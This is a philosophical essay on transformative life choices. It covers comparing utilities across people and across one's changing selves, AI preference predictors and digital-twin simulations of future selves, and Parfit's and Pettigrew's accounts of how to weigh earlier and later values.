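A report is useful only if the person giving it is similar in relevant ways to the person asking. Statisticians call the group whose results someone uses to predict their own a *reference class*. An overall figure can mislead, as in Sarah Moss's example from the last section, where half of all mothers call the birth miraculous but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. Suppose that a fifth of mothers decline one. Then 60 percent of the others must call it miraculous, since 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the overall figure of 50 percent is wrong for both groups. Moss calls the smaller group an *alternative reference class*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

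Closer matches are harder to find. A 34-year-old nurse who helped raise her brother and wants to move abroad could ask only parents who were once in that position, but each condition she adds leaves fewer people to ask, until she is relying on three or four. The trait that determines who thrives as a parent may also be one that nobody recorded.

Even a perfect match would not make two people's utilities comparable. In decision theory, a utility scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. If a set of numbers *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. So when a parent says that parenthood is worth 20 to her, nobody else can tell what that would be on their own scale.

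Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, borrows a possible remedy from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. Two *anchors*, or points at which the scales line up, would let us convert one scale to the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose that a dull evening is worth 0 on the parent's scale and 20 on the chooser's, and a wonderful holiday is worth 10 on the parent's and 50 on the chooser's. One of the parent's units then equals three of the chooser's, and something the parent values at 8 is worth 3 × 8 + 20 = 44 to the chooser. Villiger doubts that such anchors exist. Finding one would require knowing that a dull evening, for example, is exactly as good for the parent as for the chooser, which is the kind of comparison the anchors were supposed to make possible.

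The problem can reverse a decision. In Pettigrew's calculation in the last section, accepting a new life scored 12.5 and refusing it scored 10, assuming the life was worth 20 to the 70 percent of people it suited and −5 to the 30 percent it didn't. If the dissatisfied people measure in units five times as large as the chooser's, their −5 is the chooser's −25. Accepting then scores only 6.5, which is less than refusing.

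Accepting: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−25) = 6.5

Refusing: 10

Researchers usually ask people to answer in words instead, such as "liked" or "extremely liked", and number the answers from 1 to 7. Villiger objects that the steps between the words may not be equal, that people may mean different things by them, and that liking something is only part of valuing it. These objections justify a wide margin of error, but the answers still shouldn't be ignored, because someone deciding whether to make a choice that nearly everyone bitterly regrets doesn't need exact units to take that regret into account.

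Another way to avoid the problem is to ask people whether they would go back to their old life if they could, because this requires no common scale. However, the answers don't show how strongly people feel, which can be decisive when most are mildly pleased and a few are desperate.

### Preference predictors

AI might help find the right people to learn from. The most developed proposal comes from medicine, where relatives and doctors sometimes have to decide for a patient who is unconscious or confused. In 2014, Rid and Wendler described a *patient preference predictor*, which would use the preferences of similar patients to estimate what the patient would have chosen. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version in 2024, which would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts. Villiger reports that some writers would extend its use to patients who can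 still decide for themselves. One of them, Schwan, thinks it might even help justify overruling such patients when their decision goes against their deeper commitments.

Predicting what someone would choose is different from predicting how much they would value the result. The difference hardly matters for films, so a streaming service can infer people's tastes from what they watch. Villiger argues that this method is pointless for transformative choices, because the people whose choices supply the data did not know which option was best for them either. The research on disability partly supports his point. Healthy people who say they would refuse treatment rather than live with a severe disability may be relying on a bad forecast of what that life would be like. A system trained on their answers could predict perfectly what a similar patient would say and still repeat the mistake.

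A useful predictor would therefore have to estimate value. Villiger argues that it could do this in only two ways, neither of which gives people what they need. The system could use parents' ratings of parenthood, but those express other people's values. In his view, adding the chooser's personal data doesn't change this. Watching a lot of baby videos, for example, predicts nothing until the system combines it with a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. That generalisation comes from other people, so the personal data only place the chooser in a narrower reference class.

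Alternatively, the system could use only the chooser's own past. It might find that this person has always got more value from the options they wrote about more warmly. That pattern comes from their own choices, but none of those choices involved parenthood. Villiger asks why warm words about something a person has never experienced should indicate how much they will value it. He also asks what someone should do if the two methods disagree.

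One reply is that the source of a prediction doesn't matter as long as the prediction is accurate. A doctor can use other patients' recovery times to estimate how long this patient will take to recover. Parents' ratings can likewise be evidence of how much the chooser would value having a child. If warm words predicted this well, the chooser could use them too, even if nobody could explain why they worked. If the two methods disagreed, the chooser could rely more on the one with the better record.

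The reply answers the dilemma. Villiger is right that such a prediction can't explain why people would value being a parent. This limitation will trouble anyone who accepts Paul's authenticity requirement, but it gives everyone else no reason to ignore an accurate prediction.

The reply doesn't answer a further argument of Villiger's. Even if the system correctly predicts how much value parenthood will bring and how the chooser's values will shift, the chooser still has to decide how much weight to give their current and future values. Data can't settle that, because it is a question about what ought to count. Villiger concludes that AI cannot make these choices rational mainly because he thinks it cannot predict what the outcome will be worth to the chooser or make their later self less of a stranger to them. But the question of weight would remain even if AI could do both, and it would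 also remain for someone advised by a friend who was always right.

Researchers would also need to test a predictor's accuracy rather than assume it. They could record its forecasts before people become parents and compare them with what those people say some years later. Such a test would be slow, and it would be impossible for a way of life that nobody has tried.

### Talking to a simulated future self

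Some researchers hope to make a future life easier to imagine by using a *digital twin*, a language model that imitates a particular person, for instance after further training on that person's messages and writing. In principle, the twin could "become a parent" in a simulation, and the person could then ask it what had changed. Villiger points out that the twin is not the person's later self and has never raised a child. He sees no reason why a real parent who was once much like them would be less helpful. He adds that how parenthood changes people depends partly on the child they have, which no simulation could predict.

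Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested a simpler version on 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each participant named a decision they were unsure of, most often about education, work or moving, and gave two options. Software aged their photograph by 30 years, animated it and copied their voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then invented memories for an older self who had taken one of the options and answered questions as that person. The conversations lasted seven to ten minutes. Some participants met one future self, some met one for each option, and some met those two and a third who had taken an option generated by the system. A control group considered their decisions as they usually would.

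People who met a single future self seemed more likely to switch to the option that self had taken. Among those who met only the self who had taken their first option, 18.4 percent switched to that option, compared with 8.1 percent of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4 and 5.3 percent. These rates are roughly two and three times those of the control group, but the groups were so small that the first comparison is between seven people and three. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and p = 0.054), although the paper's abstract calls the effect significant.

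The evidence is firmer for the other groups. Of those who met a future self for each option, 34.2 percent changed their minds, some in each direction, compared with 10.8 percent of the control group. When the system added an option of its own, 20 percent of participants chose it, while 2.7 percent of the control group moved to an alternative outside their original two. This comparison favors the system, since members of the control group had to think of any new option themselves.

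Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test whether the simulated lives were accurate, and they warn users not to treat them as prophecies. They also designed every future self to describe a life that had gone well, so a participant who asked about law school heard only from a contented lawyer. Participants valued the future selves' reasoning and accounts of their achievements more than their emotional side, even though the language model had invented the achievements. People who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to act on their decision afterwards, so it is unclear how many would have followed through. The experiment is better evidence that a vivid preview can influence people's decisions than that it gives them accurate information about their future.

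### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can also become more accurate by changing the preferences it predicts. Villiger takes this point from Nathaniel Sharadin and illustrates it with Netflix. Suppose the service recommends a kind of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. It could revise its estimate, or it could keep recommending similar films. The viewer will probably accept many of the suggestions, because searching the whole catalogue is tedious. Psychologists have documented that repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more, so after enough of these films the viewer may like them as much as the service originally predicted.

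*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) extends the problem from films to the rest of a person's day. It argues that an AI assistant that anticipates what its user would do, and does it first, helps form the user's habits. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

Larger choices leave even more room for this, because people adapt to so much. Suppose someone is choosing between three cities and has an 80 percent chance of coming to love whichever one they live in for five years. A system that recommends one and predicts that the person will love it will be right 80 percent of the time, even if it picks the city at random or because landlords there paid for the recommendation. The reply to Villiger therefore needs a qualification. An accurate prediction about one option is a poor reason to choose it unless the person also knows how the others would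 turn out.

Researchers could measure how much a system influences the people it makes predictions about by withholding some of its forecasts and recommendations. If people who never see them come to value the outcome just as often as people who do, the system is probably only predicting. If they come to value it less often, the system is partly causing the change in values it predicts.

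## If a choice changes a person's values, which self's values should count?

Suppose a woman called Clara likes her flat, her job and her late nights. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates her present life 8 and convent life 2. A forecaster who is never wrong tells her that if she entered a convent, she would come to share the other nuns' outlook within a few years, and would then rate convent life 9 and her old life 1. If she does not enter, her values will not change.

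Clara has all the information she could want but still doesn't know what to do. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish her difficulty from the ignorance that Paul's argument relies on. Even people who knew what would follow a transformative experience would have to decide whether to choose by their present preferences, their later ones or some mixture. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational person should rely only on the preferences they have when deciding, or defer partly to the ones they expect to have.

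### The young Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". By middle age he has become a cynic. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

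People can normally release others from promises made to them. A smoker who has made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and now pleads for one is an exception, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, but the Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit concludes that if the wife accepts the usual rule about promises, she can think herself still bound only if she believes that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Her position would then be like that of someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children, since nobody would be left who could release her.

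This belief is less strange on Parfit's view of what a person is. He compares people with nations. Once historians have established how much of England's population and political system survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact to discover about whether the nation itself survived. In the same way, memories, intentions later carried out and lasting traits of character hold a person's life together. Where these connections are few, it may be more accurate to divide the life into successive selves, as historians divide Anglo-Saxon from medieval England.

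Many readers sympathise with the young man, but the case isn't a clean test of whether earlier selves should prevail, because he wants to do something generous. Suppose instead that a hard-hearted young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and that he grows kinder with age. Few people would want her to keep the promise. Readers may side with the young man in the original case mainly because they prefer his values.

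*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a modern case similar to the Russian's, except that the later values are harder to dislike. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want to leave the money to his children.

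### Letting one self decide

The simplest answer is that the earlier self's values should count, because the earlier self is the one choosing. Clara can reason only from her own values, and by those she condemns both the convent and the nun's contentment. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust about this feeling, in which the narrator dreads losing the friends he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind having lost them. Knowing that his later self won't grieve doesn't comfort him, because that is part of what he fears.

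Present values are a poor guide in some ordinary cases. Pettigrew imagines a man called Erik, whose pension scheme offers to send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then, so it would be foolish to buy it just because he likes roller coasters today. A defender of the earlier self can reply that Erik already cares whether he will enjoy himself at ninety, so his present values also give him a reason not to buy the trip. That works for Erik, but it means the later self's interests count only if the earlier self cares about them. On this view, a young man who cared nothing for his old age would do no wrong by ruining it.

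Another question is why the present self should have this authority. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, spent years wanting to be a musician and prized the emotional side of life. She has since lost all interest in both and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Hardly anyone would say that she owes it to her former self to join the band, even though that self once had the same standing that Clara claims now.

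The later self has to live with the result, which may be a reason to let her decide, but who she will be depends on the choice. If Clara stays, she will rate her life 8, and if she enters the convent, she will rate it 9. Under a rule that counts only how well her life will suit the person she has become, she should enter for a gain of one point, even though she would lose six by her present values.

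Pettigrew gives a less dramatic example. Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values directing her own work slightly less than she values conformity, but police work would give her very little chance to direct her own work. The conservation job suits her as she is. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and she expects that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more, until police work suited her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. So small an improvement in fit does not seem to justify becoming a different sort of person. If fit were all that mattered, people could do even better by acquiring values that almost any life would satisfy.

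One could instead ask which self is right about what is worth wanting. If there are facts about this, Clara should listen to whichever self is right, and so should the Russian's wife. This is most plausible where one set of values is cruel or absurd. But to settle Clara's case, the facts would have to determine how much better or worse prayer and silence are than a job and late nights, and Pettigrew finds such a strong form of objectivism implausible.

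### Being glad afterwards

Clara might reason, "If I enter, I'll be glad I did, so I should enter." Elizabeth Harman examined this form of reasoning in 2009. It often works. For example, a student who would rather watch television than revise for an exam can correctly tell herself that she'll be glad she revised. She already wants to pass, and her later gladness will come from that wish.

This reasoning fails when the choice creates the attachment that makes the person glad. Pettigrew gives an example modelled on Harman's. Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child too much to exchange them for the healthy child she could have had, so she would be glad she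 hadn't waited.

Deborah should still wait. If she didn't, it would be reasonable for her to be glad, because she would love a child who exists only because she made the worse choice. But her gladness wouldn't be evidence that she had chosen well. She would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love the other child, so expecting to be glad gives her no reason to prefer either option.

In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), Harman applied the point to advice from parents. Parents can reasonably be glad that their children exist even if their own lives are worse as a result, and they may not distinguish being glad from being better off when they recommend parenthood to others. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people report about the value of their lives. The distinction suggests that asking parents how their lives have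 gone since having children is better than asking whether they wish they hadn't had them.

Future regret can be as unhelpful a guide as future gladness, because a rule against doing what you will later regret can forbid every option. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would meet her present standards but fall short of the new ones. She would therefore regret writing it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her old standards and regret that instead.

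When a change in someone's values causes them to approve of that change, their later approval, or retrospective endorsement, is weak evidence in favor of the change. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 for the standard that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves.

The social theorist Jon Elster described a related kind of suspect contentment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people come to want less of what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. If leaving the convent would mean losing her home and all her friends, the nun's score of 1 for her old life may reflect an adaptive preference. One test would be to make leaving easy and see whether the old life regained its appeal.

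Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences that people deliberately cultivate. Pettigrew's Giang is a good example of the second kind. Giang values seriousness in everything and regards joking as a waste of time, but would like to care about seriousness a little less. His friend Gail seems to strike the right balance, and he expects that spending time with her will make him more like her. If Giang ends up enjoying frivolity, he will have got what his earlier self wanted, whereas Clara has no wish to become devout.

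Dismissing a later self's contentment merely because the change produced it would go too far. A parent's love for a child and a recovered addict's relief at being sober are also products of change. Adaptive preferences are real too. A nun who loves the convent would suffer if someone dragged her out of it, whatever made her love it. But how far Clara should rely on the nun's enthusiasm before the change depends on how that enthusiasm would come about.

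### Giving each self a weight

If neither self should decide alone, both might have a say. Pettigrew writes that he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". He argues that someone who chooses on behalf of a group can use their own best estimate of the facts, because everyone in the group wants that estimate to be accurate. But if they used only their own values, the other members would have a legitimate complaint. Pettigrew concludes that people should use their present beliefs about what is likely to happen, and a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

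Each self receives a weight, written α, and the weights add up to 1. If *u* stands for the utility that a self gives to an outcome, then:

Value of the outcome = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

The chooser then uses this value in the usual expected utility calculation. For Clara the probabilities are all 1, because the forecaster is never wrong. Let *w* be the weight on her earlier self, which leaves 1 − *w* for the nun. If both selves judge both options, the totals are:

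Staying: 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*

Entering: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Entering scores higher than staying if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 1 + 7*w*, which is true when *w* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, entering scores 5.5 and staying scores 4.5.

This calculation counts the nun's values when assessing the option of staying, although she will never exist if Clara stays. In Pettigrew's own version, only the selves who exist in an outcome help to determine its value. If Clara stays, every later self shares her present values and gives her life 8, so staying is worth 8 whatever the weights. Entering is still worth 9 − 7*w*, because Clara's present self will have existed in that life too. In this version, entering is better only if *w* is below 1/7, or about 0.14. With equal weights, entering is worth 5.5, so Clara should stay.

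So two people who agree about all the facts, and who both treat Clara's selves equally, can give her opposite advice. One reason to exclude selves who never exist is that Clara could also have become a sailor, a gambler or a hermit, and it would be odd to count the values of all these possible selves when deciding whether she should stay at home. But a life in which values never change contains no disagreement to lower its average, so excluding these selves makes it harder to justify changing, even for someone whose present values are narrow or mean.

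R. A. Briggs also gives no weight to the preferences of selves who never exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had in other circumstances, but gives present preferences no priority over future ones. This is appealing because it counts the nun's preferences if she will exist and ignores them if she won't. But it is harder to use in advance because, applied to Clara's choice, it supports whichever option she is going to take. If she will in fact enter, the nun's preferences are actual, including her low opinion of Clara's old life, and with equal weights entering beats staying by 5.5 to 4.5. If she will in fact stay, her only actual preferences are her present ones, and staying wins easily.

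The result also depends on *w*, which can be set in more than one natural way. Clara could weight her selves by how long they last. If she expects to live another 45 years and to hold her present values for 5 of them after entering, *w* is 1/9, and she should enter even on Pettigrew's version. If the change would take 10 years, *w* rises to 2/9 and she should stay. She could instead give more weight to the selves most closely connected to her as she is now. Parfit reasons similarly that someone convicted many years after a crime may be only weakly connected to the person who committed it, and so may deserve less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less for playing a smaller part. By that standard the nun's values should count for less, and Clara should probably stay.

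Pettigrew argues separately that a compromise should be a weighted average. His premise is that a compromise should lie no further than necessary from the views it combines. If we plot each self's score for staying on one axis and its score for entering on the other, Clara is at (8, 2) and the nun is at (1, 9). A compromise at (3, 3) lies about 5.1 units from Clara and 6.3 from the nun. Their equally weighted average, (4.5, 5.5), is closer to both, at about 4.9 units from each. For any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. This is a good reason to average once Clara has decided to compromise, but the young Russian would deny that he should compromise between his ideals and his later cynicism at all.

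Pettigrew also concedes that his method can rank the same options differently when the chooser describes the outcomes in more or less detail. He proposes describing each outcome so fully that further detail would make no difference to any past, present or possible future self. Clara would then have to list everything that would ever matter to the nun, and only her forecaster could tell her what that includes.

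### Putting two selves on one scale

Clara's sums treat a point on the nun's scale as worth the same as a point on her own. The last section described the problem of comparing scales between different people. Briggs pointed out that the same problem arises between one person's selves.

Suppose that life in the convent has made Clara calmer, and that the nun's points are worth half as much as Clara's. On Clara's scale the nun then gives entering 4.5 and staying 0.5. If both selves judge both options, the totals become:

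Staying: 8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 7.5*w*

Entering: 2*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) = 4.5 − 2.5*w*

Entering is now the better choice only if *w* is below 0.4, whereas before the limit was 4/7. With equal weights, Clara should now stay. On Pettigrew's version, entering isn't the better choice at any weight, because both selves value it at less than 8, the value of staying.

Pettigrew has to match the zero points of the two selves' scales as well as their units. Suppose the units match but the nun's scale starts one point too low, so her true scores are 10 for entering and 2 for staying. If both selves judge both options, the correction raises both totals equally and doesn't change which option wins. But if the nun counts only in the life where she exists, the correction raises only the total for entering, which then wins when *w* is below 1/4 rather than 1/7.

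Pettigrew rejects several standard ways of putting different selves' values on a common scale. One is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. He objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on Michael's scale and raises the scores of the outcomes above it, so he seems to value a lemon ice cream more and more. But people can't improve their lives just by imagining worse ones.

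The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to build a common scale. Clara would ask herself whether she would rather be Clara losing her job or the nun losing her faith, and many such judgements would make up the scale. She would need to see each loss as the self suffering it does. Paul denies that people can do this across a transformative experience, because they can imagine their present selves in the new situation but not take up the outlook of the person they would become.

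Another method is to use things whose value to the person hasn't changed. A police officer who now values conformity more may still like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as before. Pettigrew replies that utilities belong primarily to whole outcomes, and that a woman who has come to love police work will rate every life as a police officer more highly, whichever ice cream it contains. The gap in utility between the life with chocolate and the otherwise identical life with vanilla may stay the same. Matching that gap gives her earlier and later selves' utility scales a common unit, but not a common zero point.

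His own solution, which he calls *matching intervals*, compares a change in someone's opinion with a gap they remember. Suppose Clara once scored two other lives, giving 1 to a lonely posting abroad and 8 to a house near her closest friends. The nun remembers how large that gap of 7 points seemed. If she judges that her opinion of convent life has risen by the same amount, convent life now scores 2 + 7 = 9 on Clara's scale. If she judges that her opinion of her old life has fallen by that amount, her old life now scores 8 − 7 = 1. These two scores are enough to fix both the units and the zero point.

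This is ingenious, and people do make such comparisons, as when someone says that their liking for a friend has faded as much as their liking for a career once did. But only the later self can make them, and she must remember how strongly she used to feel. People in a study described in the last section were wrong even about whether they had come to care more or less about a partner's status. Clara would also need the comparison before she decides, so without her forecaster she would have to rely on comparisons made by women who have already become nuns.

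Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to an earlier step, Pettigrew's use of gambles to measure how strongly a single self wants something. Suppose a trip round the world scores 10 and nothing scores 0. If someone is indifferent between a trip to Italy and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the world trip and a 25 percent chance of nothing, then Italy scores 7.5. The method assumes that people care about a risk only for what it might bring them. Randell argues that this is false for mountaineering, where the danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile, and for some other transformative choices. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and her pride in staying committed depends on that risk having been real. Pettigrew accepts that gambles sometimes give wrong readings, as thermometers do. The errors would matter little where one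 option scores much higher than the others, but Clara's decision can depend on a point or two.

### Is the later self someone else?

Paul made two objections to this approach in a 2022 review of the book for The Philosophical Review. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports them, the first is that comparisons between selves may not be meaningful, and research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are at least difficult. The second is that the method treats a person's future selves as third parties. Clara wants to know what would be good for her, and a fair settlement between her and the nun she might become seems to answer a different question.

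The second objection shows what is unattractive about picturing the self as a committee, but it doesn't give Clara another way to decide. She can use the arithmetic of group decisions without believing that she is a group. Unless she ignores one self completely, she has to compare what the two selves want. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes wide agreement that future preferences can matter to a choice only if such comparisons are possible.

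Whether the nun really is a third party depends on what "the same person" means. She has Clara's body and Clara's past, so she plainly shares Clara's *numerical identity*, which means she is one and the same individual. *Practical identity* consists of the core preferences, goals and ways of living that a person acts from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Chan holds that a transformed person can keep their numerical identity but lose their practical identity, and that practical identity is the one that matters to self-interest. Chan applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because eternal happiness would outweigh anything they gave up for it. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in the practical sense, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever. By the same reasoning, the nun's 9 would not benefit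 Clara.

This goes too far. Suppose the forecaster adds that the nun will suffer years of severe back pain. Clara would fear that pain for her own sake, no matter how devout the nun is. If she has a self-interested reason to want the nun to avoid pain, it is hard to see why she would have no such reason to want the nun to be happy. Parfit's idea that selves can be connected to different degrees is easier to accept. The nun may keep Clara's memories, her jokes and her love for her brother, but lose her ambitions.

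People in the studies mentioned in the first section, by Strohminger and Nichols and later by Molouki and colleagues, treated moral character and personality as central to the self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the later study also found that people see losing a feature as drastic if they think much else about them depends on it. Someone who believes that being a philosopher shapes how they deal with everything would see giving it up as a large change in who they are. By these standards, the Russian's loss of his ideals is about as large as a change can be, whereas a new fondness for quiet evenings would hardly count. But the studies show only how people classify changes, and people's dislike of a change affects how they classify it. When the young man tells his wife that he would cease to exist, he may partly be expressing how much he despises the man he might become.

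Families face the same uncertainty when a relative with dementia contradicts instructions written before the illness. Treating the later self as a different person would not clearly favour the earlier one, because people have no general right to make decisions for others. If the middle-aged Russian is someone new, the young man signed away an inheritance that would belong to someone else. Parfit finds it plausible that a person making a promise can bind only their present self, so the wife may no longer be bound if she has also changed a great deal. If her husband is still the man she married, he can release her from her promise. She may still have a good reason to refuse him, because the peasants need the land more than he does.

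## What could justify the choice if expected value cannot?

Many people would not want to settle Clara's future by calculating expected value, even with all the right numbers. When Ullmann-Margalit asked people informally about big decisions, some thought it wrong to be rational about them and felt that beyond a certain point one ought to follow one's gut. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), whose experiments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, described a choice between two romantic partners, one a better match on paper and the other someone the chooser clicked with. Participants strongly favoured the second. They also favoured intuition in other choices that they thought were about being true to oneself.

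People's preference for intuition doesn't show that intuition justifies anything. Philosophers have proposed four other ways to justify a transformative choice, none of which requires the chooser to know how much the new life will be worth.

### Choosing in order to discover

Paul's own answer is *revelation*. People can't know what parenthood will be worth to them, but they can know whether they want to find out what it is like and who they will become. The value of this discovery doesn't depend on whether the new life turns out to be happy, so the chooser can judge it in advance. Someone who would rather not find out can rationally refuse.

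Revelation, or learning what an experience is like, works well as a reason for a traveller to try an unfamiliar fruit. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, gives a weightier example. A woman is thinking of becoming a soldier because she wants to know what battle is like, not out of patriotism or family tradition, so revelation gives her a reason to enlist.

Most people facing such choices want other things more than they want to discover what a new life is like. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen illustrates this with invented numbers for someone deciding whether to have a child. Finding out what it is like to be that child's parent is worth 10, and finding out what it is like to remain childless is worth 5. Kauppinen counts each discovery as a gain in the life that includes it and a loss in the life that doesn't. The experience of being a parent could be worth anything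 from −100 to 100, and a childless life anything from 20 to 60.

Having a child: 10 − 5 + (−100 to 100)

Not having a child: 5 − 10 + (20 to 60)

Revelation favours having the child by 10 points, but the unknown part could outweigh that many times over. If the childless life were worth 40, for example, parenthood would have to be worth more than 30 for having a child to be better, and the chooser has no idea whether it is. The 10 points are also too high, because Kauppinen's method counts each discovery twice.

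Paul told Kauppinen that she does not fully endorse the claim that revelation alone can justify such choices. Her reply to Reuter and Messerli also counts against that claim, because if the unknown value of living with a child might swamp everything else, it could surely swamp curiosity.

Kauppinen adds that both options usually bring a discovery. A childless person of 30 doesn't know what it is like to be childless at 80, so a wish for revelation doesn't clearly favour either choice. The same difficulty arises in choosing between two new lives, such as emigrating and entering a convent. People can be more curious about one life than another, but it would be strange to choose how to spend the next 40 years on that basis.

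Revelation is also a poor reason to give the other people involved. McQueen imagines someone who asks their spouse "Why did you marry me?" and hears "To find out what it would be like." The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply to any self-interested reason for marrying. But the objection doesn't apply to someone who marries for love, or who has a child because they want to care for one.

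McQueen proposes that people rely mainly on their present practical identity, including their roles and commitments. For example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, can decide to work in a Syrian hospital because she cares about helping people in need, whatever the work turns out to be like. Kauppinen likewise recommends choosing what would continue one's life story well, as when a couple see a child as the next stage of their relationship. These are good reasons that don't depend on knowing how the new life will feel. But they let the earlier self's values settle the choice, so they can't help anyone who doubts that those values should settle it.

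### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard looks for the justification in a long process rather than a single decision. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes starting a doctorate in classics in her early twenties, when she could have said only vaguely that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Plato, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to come to like classics, not sampling it as one might sample an ice cream.

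Callard calls this *aspiration*, and contrasts it with the time she gave up vegetarianism. Her relatives in Hungary kept cooking meat for her, and she decided that a good guest would eat and enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she could see exactly what the change was for. An aspirant can't see this as clearly, because she is still trying to acquire the value that would justify the effort.

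Aspirants act on what Callard calls *proleptic reasons*, which stand in for a value that the person does not yet fully grasp. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains this with her example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade, but Brad would happily take it without learning to appreciate music. Jane may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that didn't also help her to love music. Part of her reason for listening appeals to her as she is now, and the rest is the value of music, which only the person she is trying to become can fully see. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, therefore says that the aspirant "looks up to" her later self, whose values are the standard for judging the earlier self's efforts.

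Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he kept at it because he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. His reasons changed, but at every stage he had enough ordinary ones to continue. Jane has ordinary reasons too, since people she respects love music and she wants to understand why. Katsafanas seems to be right, but Callard's more important claim still holds, which is that a person can rationally spend years working towards a value they only partly understand. It helps to have someone to learn from. Katsafanas points out that all of Callard's aspirants do, but the first person to try a new way of life would not.

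Callard holds that people can aspire only to something good, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. But a boy who admires the local gangsters could do everything Jane does. He could study them, force himself through the parts that disgust him, feel ashamed of his squeamishness and slowly come to see the appeal. On Callard's definition he isn't aspiring, but he can't tell that from his own experience because, like Jane, he doesn't yet fully grasp what he is pursuing. Aspirants therefore need some independent evidence that the value is real, such as the opinion of people who know the life well and gain nothing by recruiting others to it.

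Sudden changes are harder to fit into this account. According to Thomason's review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Callard treats the moment when a couple say "let's go for it" and try for a baby as one step in a longer journey. That describes many planned pregnancies, but not an unplanned one, Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, or the vampire's bite, which would supply the new values without any effort from the person bitten.

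Other sudden events only begin a slow process of learning. In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) discusses Mike May, who had an operation in 1999 that restored part of his sight after 43 years of blindness. Afterwards, May still had difficulty picking out a can of Coke in a shop, or looking at someone while talking to them. He had to learn gradually how to live as a sighted person, and someone in his position could aspire to value that life.

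### Committing when reasons run out

Chang doesn't think events like May's operation pose a special problem for ordinary theories of choice, because people can usually give them a rough value and can take their expected future preferences into account when forming their present ones. She is more interested in choices that are themselves transformative. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone. On Chang's view, the surgeon may change who she is simply by making this choice, before she treats any patients there.

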